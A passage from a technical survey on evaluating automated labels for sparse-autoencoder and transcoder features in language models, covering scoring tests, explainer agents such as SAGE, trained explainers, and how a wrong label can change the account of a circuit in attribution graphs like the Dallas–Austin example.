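Fixing the divergence makes comparisons between features fairer, but the activations can still be unrealistic. To reach the same divergence, a feature with little direct effect on the output may need an activation far above any that occurs on ordinary text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also set features to negative values for half of the steered texts, although an SAE feature is never negative in normal use. A label that passes such a test may describe what the feature does only under artificial conditions. Repeating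 the test at activation levels found in ordinary text would help rule this out.

Tests can also miss side effects. A label about reputation could pass the output test even if the intervention made the model ignore its instructions or write ungrammatical sentences, because the judge only has to match the label to the right texts. Liu and colleagues tried an existing filter that selects features by how strongly they shift the probabilities of their top tokens. On a benchmark that also grades fluency and instruction-following, the selected features did about 6% worse than the unfiltered set. They found that large shifts in the expected tokens often came with worse writing, at least in this small model.

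The judge may accept a vague label. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, the two wrong sets of texts come from random features, so a rough description is often enough to identify the right one. Texts from features with similar directions would make the test harder, as hard negatives do in detection. An early version of DAFI's output score had a related weakness. It rewarded labels for covering promoted tokens but did not penalise them for covering suppressed ones, so very broad labels scored well.

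DAFI's rating of the connection between two labels is the most subjective of its scores, because a language model can find some link between almost any two subjects. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the judgements, its pass decisions matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 87% of the time for the output score and 80% for the connection. In a sample of 40 features, two human raters agreed with the system's pass decisions on the connection for 95% and 92.5% of features, but both raters co-wrote the paper.

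Some effects appear only when many units change together. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, neurons in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 XL affected the answers only when the researchers swapped them across several consecutive layers. A single neuron there could have an accurate label and a real role but still fail the test because other neurons carry the same information.

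Testing larger groups solves that problem but makes a successful swap weaker evidence for the labels, because swapping every neuron in a large enough part of the model will change the answer whatever the labels are. A successful swap therefore supports the labels only if swapping the labelled group works better than swapping other groups of the same size. This comparison is equally important when researchers suppress or swap labelled groups of features to test an account of a circuit.

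## Explainers that test and revise their own labels

Most pipelines ask the explainer for a label only once, but an explainer can also use test results to revise its label. If text about music videos leaves a "video" feature inactive, for example, the explainer can narrow the label. Researchers have built agents that run such experiments themselves, and have trained explainers on the results. The resulting labels do much better when the test is to write new text that activates the feature. They showed no gain on detection and fuzzing in the main comparison, however, and it is unclear whether the explainers, the scorers or the features are the cause.

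### An audit of 50 labels

In a 2026 forum post, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The explainer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. By their criteria, a label should cover most of the feature's activations, take one or two short sentences, survive attempts to break it, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed:

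- Seven had the wrong scope.
- Seven described the inputs of features that are better described by their outputs.
- Two were factually wrong. One label said "short substrings" for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, although the pattern was simply temporal information in formal event announcements.

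The 38% failure rate has a margin of error of about 13 points and reflects a demanding standard. Only the nine labels with the wrong scope or wrong facts clearly misdescribe what activates the feature. The three unclear labels were technically correct, and a label for an output feature can still predict activation well (one scored 85.5% on detection).

### An agent with a researcher's tools

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these faults, again with Claude Haiku 4.5. For each feature, it can:

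1. Collect evidence, including the strongest excerpts, excerpts from the rest of the activation range, inactive excerpts and the tokens that the feature promotes.
2. Form a hypothesis and write text to test it. Some texts should activate the feature and some should not. Others come in pairs that differ only in the supposed trigger, or try to break the hypothesis.
3. Steer the model with the feature to look for effects on its output.
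4. Score a draft label, revise it, and save findings to reread before writing the final version.

In one run, such tests showed that a feature responds to recorded evidence, not to the word "video" in general. In another, a feature that responds to nouns related to television had been labeled as responding to the preposition "on", and the agent corrected the label.

These improvements did not show up in the average scores. The researchers compared the agent's labels for 27 features with labels from delphi and from interpretability experts who could test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored the labels.

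| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

In the post's summary, the experts score 58%, the agent 82% and delphi 84%, but the first figure is a detection score and the other two are overall averages. The experts trail the agent by 23 points and delphi by 27 on detection alone, and by 14 and 16 points on the overall average. The agent and delphi are hard to rank against each other because each had the best label for 13 features.

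The agent used its tools poorly. For one feature it tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded the label 45 times to gain two percentage points. In several runs it found a correct label and revised it into a worse one. The researchers had added steering for output features, but the agent rarely used it because a label that describes outputs does not raise detection or fuzzing scores. Running the agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

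A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both the agent and delphi, without investigating anything. Some of its lead may be luck, since choosing the highest of several noisy scores raises the average score even when the labels are equally good.

### Why a precise label scored 59%

One of the 27 features is active on the phrase "so far". delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

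The extra detail cannot explain a drop of this size if the scorer applied both labels correctly. Suppose the test had equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, as delphi's tests usually do. With r and f again as the shares of active and inactive excerpts that the scorer accepts,

score = (r + 1 − f) / 2

A score of 97.5% requires r to be at least 0.95, so with the short label the scorer accepted nearly every active excerpt. Any text that contains "so far" also fits the longer label, but that label's score of 59% means that r was only 0.18 higher than f. If the scorer rejected every inactive excerpt, it also rejected 82% of the active ones, even though most of those must have fitted the label.

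The example also shows how little a scorer can reward precision. The longer label could have scored at most 2.5 points higher than the short one, but it scored 38.5 points lower. The extra phrases probably added little anyway, since they can account for at most about 5% of the active excerpts.

The wording may have caused part of the problem. The expert's label begins with "activates on" and describes single tokens within phrases, while detection tests labels on whole excerpts. Scoring a plainer version, such as "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'", would separate the effect of the wording from that of the detail.

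Other low scores have different causes. An expert described one feature as predicting a next token related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, as expected for a label that describes outputs, while delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. But output features made up only 14% of the audit. If four of the 27 features were like this one, they would account for about 4.5 points of the experts' 27-point deficit.

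A third expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection, although it had passed the researchers' manual tests. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score this low suggests that the label pointed to the wrong excerpts or that the scorer consistently misread it. The experts' labels may therefore not always have been better than delphi's.

### Larger gains on other tests

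Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, report much better results from a similar agent. It uses GPT-5 throughout and works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 receives the ten strongest excerpts and proposes four hypotheses.
2. It writes a test text for each hypothesis, and the researchers' software measures the feature's activation on it.
3. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or writes another test for it.
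4. It combines the accepted hypotheses into a label, which can list several meanings.

The comparison labels also came from GPT-5, but in one pass with Neuronpedia's method. The researchers tested ten random features in each of four layers of three models, or 120 features in all. What they call generative accuracy is the share of texts written from the label that activate the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. Their predictive accuracy is a simulation score on new excerpts. These are the averages over the four layers:

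| Model studied | Generative, one pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Ten features per layer is a small sample, but SAGE had higher generative accuracy in all 12 layers and higher predictive accuracy in 11, with one tie. The gain was larger for generative accuracy, the test most like SAGE's own procedure, since both involve writing text from a hypothesis and measuring the activation. This similarity doesn't make the gain illusory, because one-pass labels tend to be too broad and the procedure exposes such errors. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one Qwen feature covered all contractions with "n't", but SAGE's tests showed that "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and SAGE narrowed the label to "can't".

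The extra precision can make labels harder to read. SAGE's label for the "can't" feature also includes the phrase "orthography/punctuation/newline robust", which would probably fail Parkhamchuk and Payne's test of clarity.

Ma and colleagues also try to fix labels that are too broad or miss a second meaning. Their method builds each label from separate components and revises it repeatedly with a tree-based procedure. They report that both changes improve the labels. They also found biases in existing methods by using hard negatives.

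*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) provides weaker evidence for revision. Its agent starts from a one-pass label, revises it up to four times, and ranks all the versions on seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

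Each original label was ranked against four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The researchers interpret these figures as a consistent improvement, but the results for Gemini and Claude are about what chance would produce. Claude's result covers only 60 features, and a revision ranked first for 50 of them, compared with 48 expected by chance. GPT-4o mini's revisions ranked first less often than chance predicts, which suggests that they were on average worse than its original labels. A fairer control would compare the four revisions with four fresh one-pass labels.

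### Training an explainer on activations

An alternative is to train the explainer on test results so that it writes better labels the first time. He and colleagues trained explainers from the instruction-tuned versions of the models they studied: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. The explainer receives a feature's direction instead of excerpts. Training has three stages:

1. The explainer learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels.
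2. It writes several candidate labels for each new feature. Another language model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
3. Training makes the explainer more likely to write the best candidate and less likely to write a plausible one that scored lower. The researchers then repeat the second and third stages once.

The table averages results over six layers, two from each model. "Input" and "output" refer to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests. Guessing succeeds on the output test a third of the time.

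| Explainer | Written texts that activate the feature | Input test passed | Output test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| Trained explainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

A more capable explainer helped a lot with inputs but very little with outputs. The trained explainers, which have 8 to 27 billion parameters, did better still on average. They lead on written texts partly because they were trained on almost the same measure, but they also improved on the output test, which the training did not reward.

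Their labels were also more distinctive. On a measure of how often unrelated features receive similar labels, Neuronpedia's default labels for 2,000 Llama features scored 15.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scored 6.7%, and the trained explainer's scored 3.7%.

Tests on written texts and the input test don't measure recall, so a label that names one reliable trigger scores as well as one that names every trigger. The label "the phrase 'so far'" would score very well even if the feature were active on "to date" just as often. The training score could make this problem worse, because a candidate needs only one text that activates the feature strongly. The gains of SAGE and the trained explainers therefore show that their labels are more precise, but not that they are more complete.

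Meng and colleagues also use only the feature's direction, and train Gemma 3 to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label from it. In 2024, *Self-explaining SAE features* tried a similar method, using the model under study to describe its own features, and found that the errors differed from those in labels written from excerpts.

The largest version, with Gemma 3 27B, learned from 48,000 labels. Its labels for new features agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% to 81% of the time, depending on the test set. Before training, agreement was only 1% to 3%, so the model did learn to extract some meaning from the directions.

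This measures agreement, not accuracy. The judge, a Qwen3 model, counted two labels as agreeing even if one was a broader version of the other, so it would miss many labels that were too broad or too narrow. The researchers also restricted the test sets to features with clear patterns and labels that fitted them. Such features may be uncommon. Before filtering, the researchers inspected 200 random features of Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern in the top excerpts for 155. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45.

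### Explainers, scorers or features

The plateau in detection scores does not seem to come mainly from weak explainers. In Paulo and colleagues' earlier study, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person all had nearly the same median detection and fuzzing scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 did make avoidable mistakes, and stronger models wrote more precise labels in He and colleagues' tests. A better explainer therefore seems to help most on tests that penalise overly broad labels, and detection with random inactive excerpts hardly penalises them.

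Nearly all these explainers date from 2025 or earlier. One exception is DAFI, which runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and greatly improved its output labels by revising them. The strongest models of 2026 might gain more from experiments than Haiku did. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It tested agents on the reverse task of finding the feature of Gemma 2 9B that best matches a given concept. For each of 20 concepts, the agents wrote test texts, measured activations and chose from 131,072 features.

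The best agent at separating text about the concept from other text, including deliberately confusing examples, was Kimi K3, which scored 92.9 out of 100, while features chosen by experts scored 98.9. The best agent at steering the model towards the concept was Grok 4.6, which scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. Some of the experts' features came from public presets for steering, which probably widened that gap. Models that were more capable in general did better overall, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but the agents still often misread their own measurements. More capable explainers would therefore probably run better experiments than Haiku did, though they would still make mistakes.

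The second possibility is that scorers can't use precise labels. The "so far" case is direct evidence for this. The embedding scores also fit, because they require no judgement from a language model and the experts were less than two points behind on them. However, embedding scores are a crude measure that agrees only weakly with human ratings. Further evidence comes from sorting the 27 features by how much of their activation falls on their single most common token:

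| Share of activation on one token | Features | Experts | Agent | delphi | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 10–20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

The experts scored 20 points below delphi on the features in the top row, which should be the easiest to describe. A scorer that struggles with qualified labels would explain this gap better than features that have no clean description or experts who didn't understand them.

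Parkhamchuk and Payne prefer the third explanation, that many features have no clean description, though they call their evidence weak. They note that more than 98% of a feature's activations fall below the strongest range, and that the excerpts for these weaker activations are much noisier. A label that covers them all needs qualifications, which then cause scoring errors. They also cite the table's last column, where the best score falls from 91.6% to 76.7% as the activation spreads over more tokens.

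But that fall also fits the second explanation, since a scorer may find a pattern harder to recognise when it involves many different words. The low expert scores are not evidence of a ceiling either, because a ceiling would stop the experts from scoring higher than delphi but would not make them score lower.

The 155 features without a coherent pattern are better evidence for the third explanation, because people judged them without a scorer. Some of them may be output features, though. Poor features can't be the whole problem, because about half the labels for features with a clear pattern were wrong, and SAGE improved labels without changing the SAEs.

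The detection score may be too coarse to show when labels improve. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. If that difference is only 0.03, the difference between a good label and a slightly better one could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

Rescoring the labels for the same 27 features with a stronger model, such as a leading 2026 one, would help to decide between these explanations. The experts' scores should rise sharply if Haiku had misapplied their labels, and change little if the problem lay in the labels or the features. Testing the same labels for precision on newly written text, and for recall on randomly chosen active excerpts, would show whether the experts' labels were more accurate than delphi's.

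## How one wrong label changes the account of a circuit

Most tests grade labels one at a time, but people who study how a model reached an answer read many labels together. They look for a circuit, a set of units that jointly produce some behaviour. They often use an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Software computes these influences without using labels, so a wrong label doesn't change any number in the graph. But people then use the labels to explain what the graph shows, so one wrong label can change their account of how the model reached its answer.

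### How labels enter the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their graphs from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each add to the output of several layers. They hold the model's attention fixed on the prompt they are studying, so the direct influence of feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t)

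The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the most likely next tokens and for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The software follows every path through the graph to calculate each node's influence on the output, then deletes the least influential nodes. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

Hundreds of nodes can still remain. Researchers label them and group those that play the same role on the prompt into a "supernode". In a prompt about an acronym, for example, they grouped three features active on "Digital" because only the word's first letter, D, mattered. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human-written ones more reliable.

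*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, which combines with groups about capitals to activate "say Austin". A second path runs from "Dallas" to the answer without passing through "Texas". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report both paths in Gemma 2 2B.

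The conclusion that the model reasons in two steps depends on the label "Texas". A reader could tell from the influences alone that something lies between "Dallas" and "say Austin", but not that it represents a state.

### Labels and groups from a language model

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the job to GPT-5 mini, using transcoder features of Gemma 2 2B:

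1. For each feature in the pruned graph, GPT-5 mini receives five excerpts that activate it, the tokens it most promotes and suppresses, and the prompt under study. It writes a label of up to five words and a short elaboration.
2. It receives the labels of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
3. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50. It can add a feature to a group, leave it out or, rarely, start a new group.
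4. In a refining pass, it merges groups that mean the same thing on this prompt, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

In steps 2 to 4, it also has the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens. It does not have the features' layers, their positions in the prompt or their influences on each other, so it groups features by their labels alone. A graph costs about 5 to 60 cents, depending on its size.

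Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. For each group, a language model wrote a description from the labels of its features, and a judge took two tests. In text detection, the judge had to pick the five excerpts out of ten that activate features in the group. In feature detection, it had to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to the group.

| Groups | Text detection | Feature detection | Features per group |
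|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.8% | 66.6% | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 81.7% | 80.8% | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, all features | 83.2% | 93.4% | 26.4 |
| Random | 54.7% | 22.1% | not given |
| Guessing | 50% | 10% | |

Human and automated groups do about equally well on text detection. The pipeline's lead on feature detection means less, because that test compares feature labels with group descriptions based on those labels. If GPT-5 mini labelled a Texas feature "Brazilian football", the group's description would mention Brazilian football and the judge's match would count as correct, so the test can't detect a label that misdescribes its feature. The test also favours the pipeline because the pipeline groups features by these labels, whereas a person can group them by their role in the graph.

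Text detection uses real excerpts, so it could reveal the error in the label "Brazilian football". It would probably miss a label that is only too broad, because the five wrong excerpts come from features outside every group. Other detection tests without hard negatives have the same weakness. Patel and colleagues also tested individual labels. They gave the judge a feature's excerpts and promoted tokens and asked it to choose the right label from ten. The judge chose correctly 79.9% of the time, so for about one feature in five either the label or the judge was at fault.

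For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one (50 about states and 50 about countries), the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country. For two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the pipeline missed. Suppressing the intermediate groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely. These questions are easy, though, because the intermediate step has an obvious name and GPT-5 mini can work it out from the prompt.

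Arithmetic was harder. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers along parallel paths, one for the last digit of the sum and one for its rough size. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 additions and got 1,885 groups, of which only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% had names for surface tokens, such as a particular digit, and 29% had names for the output of a number. Labels this coarse could hardly reveal how Gemma adds, which may differ somewhat from how Haiku does. The groups still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection in a sample of 20 graphs.

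### Labels from the prompts under study

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, take a different approach. Instead of collecting excerpts from general text, they measure what each unit did on the prompts they want to explain. Their units are neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For a neuron with activation m, they calculate two lists on each prompt:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to next token j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

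Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, yⱼ is the logit of a possible next token, and the derivatives measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. The first list shows which words in the prompt influenced the neuron's activation, and the second shows which answers the neuron promoted or suppressed.

An algorithm groups neurons whose lists are similar in both respects. Language models then write an input label and an output label for each group and score both by simulation. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, the models' input labels scored 0.77 and an expert's scored 0.78. The models' output labels scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65, but this comparison favors the models because the researchers kept the best of their 20 attempts at each label.

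These labels avoid the error of describing what a neuron does on unrelated text, but the grouping can hide a step even when every label is correct. The human annotators had separate groups for "Dallas" and "Texas", while ADAG's algorithm produced a single group called "Dallas Texas". A likely reason is that both sets of neurons trace back to the token "Dallas" and forward to the answer "Austin", so their lists look alike even if one set activates the other.

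Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that gets the model to give harmful advice about pills. They set the activation of each of five groups to zero or doubled it, and counted how many of 50 responses gave harmful advice. Without any change, 28% did.

| Label of the group | Harmful advice, group at zero | Harmful advice, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
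| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its label suggests, since removing a "safety redirect" made harmful advice much more common. For the last two, an auditor who relied on the labels would have expected the opposite of what happened. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful advice, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it. Both differences are too large to be due to chance.

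The labels may still correctly describe the groups' direct effects on the next token. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group is involved in following instructions generally, and the "medication safety deflection" group could be too.

### One label changed in the Dallas circuit

The following example and its numbers are invented. The prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the graph has four features, whose correct labels are "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". "Texas" gets all its input from "Dallas". "Say Austin" gets 50% of its input from "Texas", 20% directly from "Dallas" and 30% from "capital".

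"Dallas" therefore accounts for 70% of the input to "say Austin", with 50% passing through "Texas" and 20% bypassing it. A reader would conclude that the model mostly works out the state first, but also partly goes from Dallas to Austin directly.

If the label "Texas" were changed to "Southern place names" and every influence stayed the same, GPT-5 mini would have little basis for keeping the feature apart from "Dallas", which is also a Southern place name. An explainer could easily write this broader label if its five excerpts mentioned Houston, San Antonio and some Texas counties. Patel and colleagues' example of a sensible merge on this prompt combines the surrounding Southern states but keeps Texas separate. The pipeline can do that only if a label mentions Texas.

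If the two features merge, the influence of one on the other is inside the group and disappears from the diagram:

| | With "Texas" | With "Southern place names" |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Dallas, Texas, capital, say Austin | Southern places, capital, say Austin |
| Input to "say Austin" | Texas 50%, Dallas 20%, capital 30% | Southern places 70%, capital 30% |
| Main path | Dallas → Texas → say Austin | Southern places → say Austin |
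| Account | The model identifies the state, then recalls its capital | The model associates Southern places with Austin |

Suppressing the relabelled feature would not reveal the mistake, because "Austin" should become less likely under either account. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, setting the real "Dallas Texas" group to zero cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, which is consistent with both accounts.

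The answers that replaced "Austin" are slightly more informative. "Oklahoma", the first word of "Oklahoma City", rose to 22.1%, and "Atlanta" rose to 11.8%. Both cities are Southern capitals. If the group had mainly carried the information that the city was in the South, removing it should have made those answers less likely too.

A swap is a better test. A researcher could suppress the disputed feature and activate one that represents Georgia. If the disputed feature represents "Texas", the answer should change to "Atlanta". If it represents "Southern place names", there is no reason to expect that change, because a Georgia feature belongs to the same category. The reverse swap tests the feature more directly. The researcher would activate it in a question about Oakland, with the California features suppressed, and check whether the model answers "Austin" or just becomes more likely to name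 Southern cities.

Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model answered "Sacramento". Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried this kind of swap on Gemma 2 2B for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. The answer changed to the intended capital for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features.

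That figure counts more than swaps of the intermediate step, however. The researchers could swap the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination, and they counted a pair as a success if any version worked. Swapping "say Austin" for "say Sacramento" would change the answer even if the model never represented a state. Only a swap limited to the state features can settle whether "Texas" is the right label for the intermediate step.

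### Which labels an account depends on

A wrong label does the most damage on a feature with a large influence on the output, because that feature accounts for more of the answer. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, the 50 most influential features also determine the initial groups, and the rest mostly have to fit into them. Once a "Southern places" group exists, the pipeline is likely to add features for Houston or Louisiana to it. Influence is also a better guide than label scores to which labels need checking, since those scores often rank features inconsistently.

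The number of features behind each step also matters. Suppose each label has an 80% chance of being right, close to the 79.9% from the ten-label test, and errors are independent. A step that rests on one feature has the wrong label 20% of the time, and an account with four such steps has every label right only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. If a step rests on five features, the chance that most of its labels are wrong is only 6%. The benefit of extra features is probably smaller in practice, because one explainer tends to make the same mistake on similar features.

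The public human annotation of the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B sorts 21 features into five groups, so most steps don't depend on a single label. Such grouping may be why Ameisen and colleagues could find much of the structure in their graphs with imperfect labels.

Mislabelling is a particular risk for output features, because a label that describes their inputs can remove a step from the account of the circuit. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which makes it look like a detector for that word. They ran five related prompts and found that it also peaks on "the" and "as" where "capital" is about to appear, so they labelled it "say capital". Patel and colleagues tell GPT-5 mini to leave features for grammatical words out of the groups, so the account would omit this feature if its label were "the word 'is'".

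A label can also be right in general and wrong for the prompt. In a graph that explains why a model says Michael Jordan plays basketball, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. An explainer that received only the excerpts with the strongest activations would probably label the feature "synergy", and a pipeline would then discard it as irrelevant. This problem can occur with any feature whose label omits a secondary meaning.

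### Corrected labels in published work

There seems to be no documented case of a corrected label overturning a published account of a circuit. The closest example is a mistake that Ameisen and colleagues report in their own work on addition. One feature of Claude 3.5 Haiku is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers had mistaken it for a feature that represents sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the text excerpts they were working from. Because the task was arithmetic, they could check the label exactly by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

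Lindsey and colleagues describe such features as a memorised addition table, which turns the last digits of two numbers into the last digit of their sum. With the wrong label, the account of the circuit would leave out this step, and the model would seem to have the last digit of the sum already.

In this case the graph itself could have exposed the error. If a feature gets its input directly from the two numbers, that input is a sum of one part for each number. Write f(x + y) for the feature's input when the model adds x and y. Then

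f(1 + 4) + f(2 + 3) = f(1 + 3) + f(2 + 4)

A feature for sums of 5 would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. A feature at this early stage therefore can't represent a sum in general, even if the excerpts suggest that it does. Few subjects allow such a strict check, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling errors to be worse for features about things like refusals.

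In the two Anthropic papers, Lindsey and colleagues call their labels "very rough interpretations", and Ameisen and colleagues say theirs are typically "much too coarse" to account for exactly when features are active. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the label "say 'during'" on 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all 12, so the label is too broad for any single feature. The broad label hardly affects the account of one prompt, but it would mislead a reader who expected the same feature to explain another prompt.

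Published accounts of a circuit sometimes conflict for reasons other than a wrong label. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a study in which the company Goodfire used transcoders to examine how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number. Goodfire's account differed somewhat from an earlier one, but Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how transcoders divide up the computation, not to a corrected label.

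### Graphs as sources of hypotheses

Researchers who use attribution graphs can reasonably reply that a graph is only meant to suggest hypotheses. Patel and colleagues say so explicitly, and Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and groups before measuring any effects, then tested their accounts on the original model. A bad label may also look odd beside its neighbours. If the graph for a question about a state's capital contains "Dallas" and "capital" but no state, a reader has good reason to look again at the label "Southern place names". A few more prompts would then help, because a feature that means Texas should be active for Houston and San Antonio and inactive for Atlanta.

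This works best when the reader already knows roughly what to expect. For an unfamiliar behaviour, a one-step account may look complete, and suppression, the obvious test, would appear to confirm it. Context can also make a wrong label look right. If the prompt mentions Dallas, GPT-5 mini could write "Texas" for a feature that responds to the whole South. Patel and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the model to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity, but they don't test how well that instruction works.

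Labels also influence which hypotheses people consider. In a trial of open-ended exploration, Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was, based partly on whether its mechanism was unexpected. GPT-5.4 received the names of the groups and a sample of feature labels, but no excerpts to check them against. A wrong label can easily make an ordinary graph look surprising, so this kind of search will tend to pick out labelling errors along with real discoveries.

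The researchers reviewed the ten graphs that passed the filter and found two interesting. In one, the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" doesn't mention water, but it activated features about rivers. Gemma's next word was "Fork", and when the researchers let it continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This continuation supports the river labels, and Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. They do not report suppressing the river features to see whether the continuation changes.
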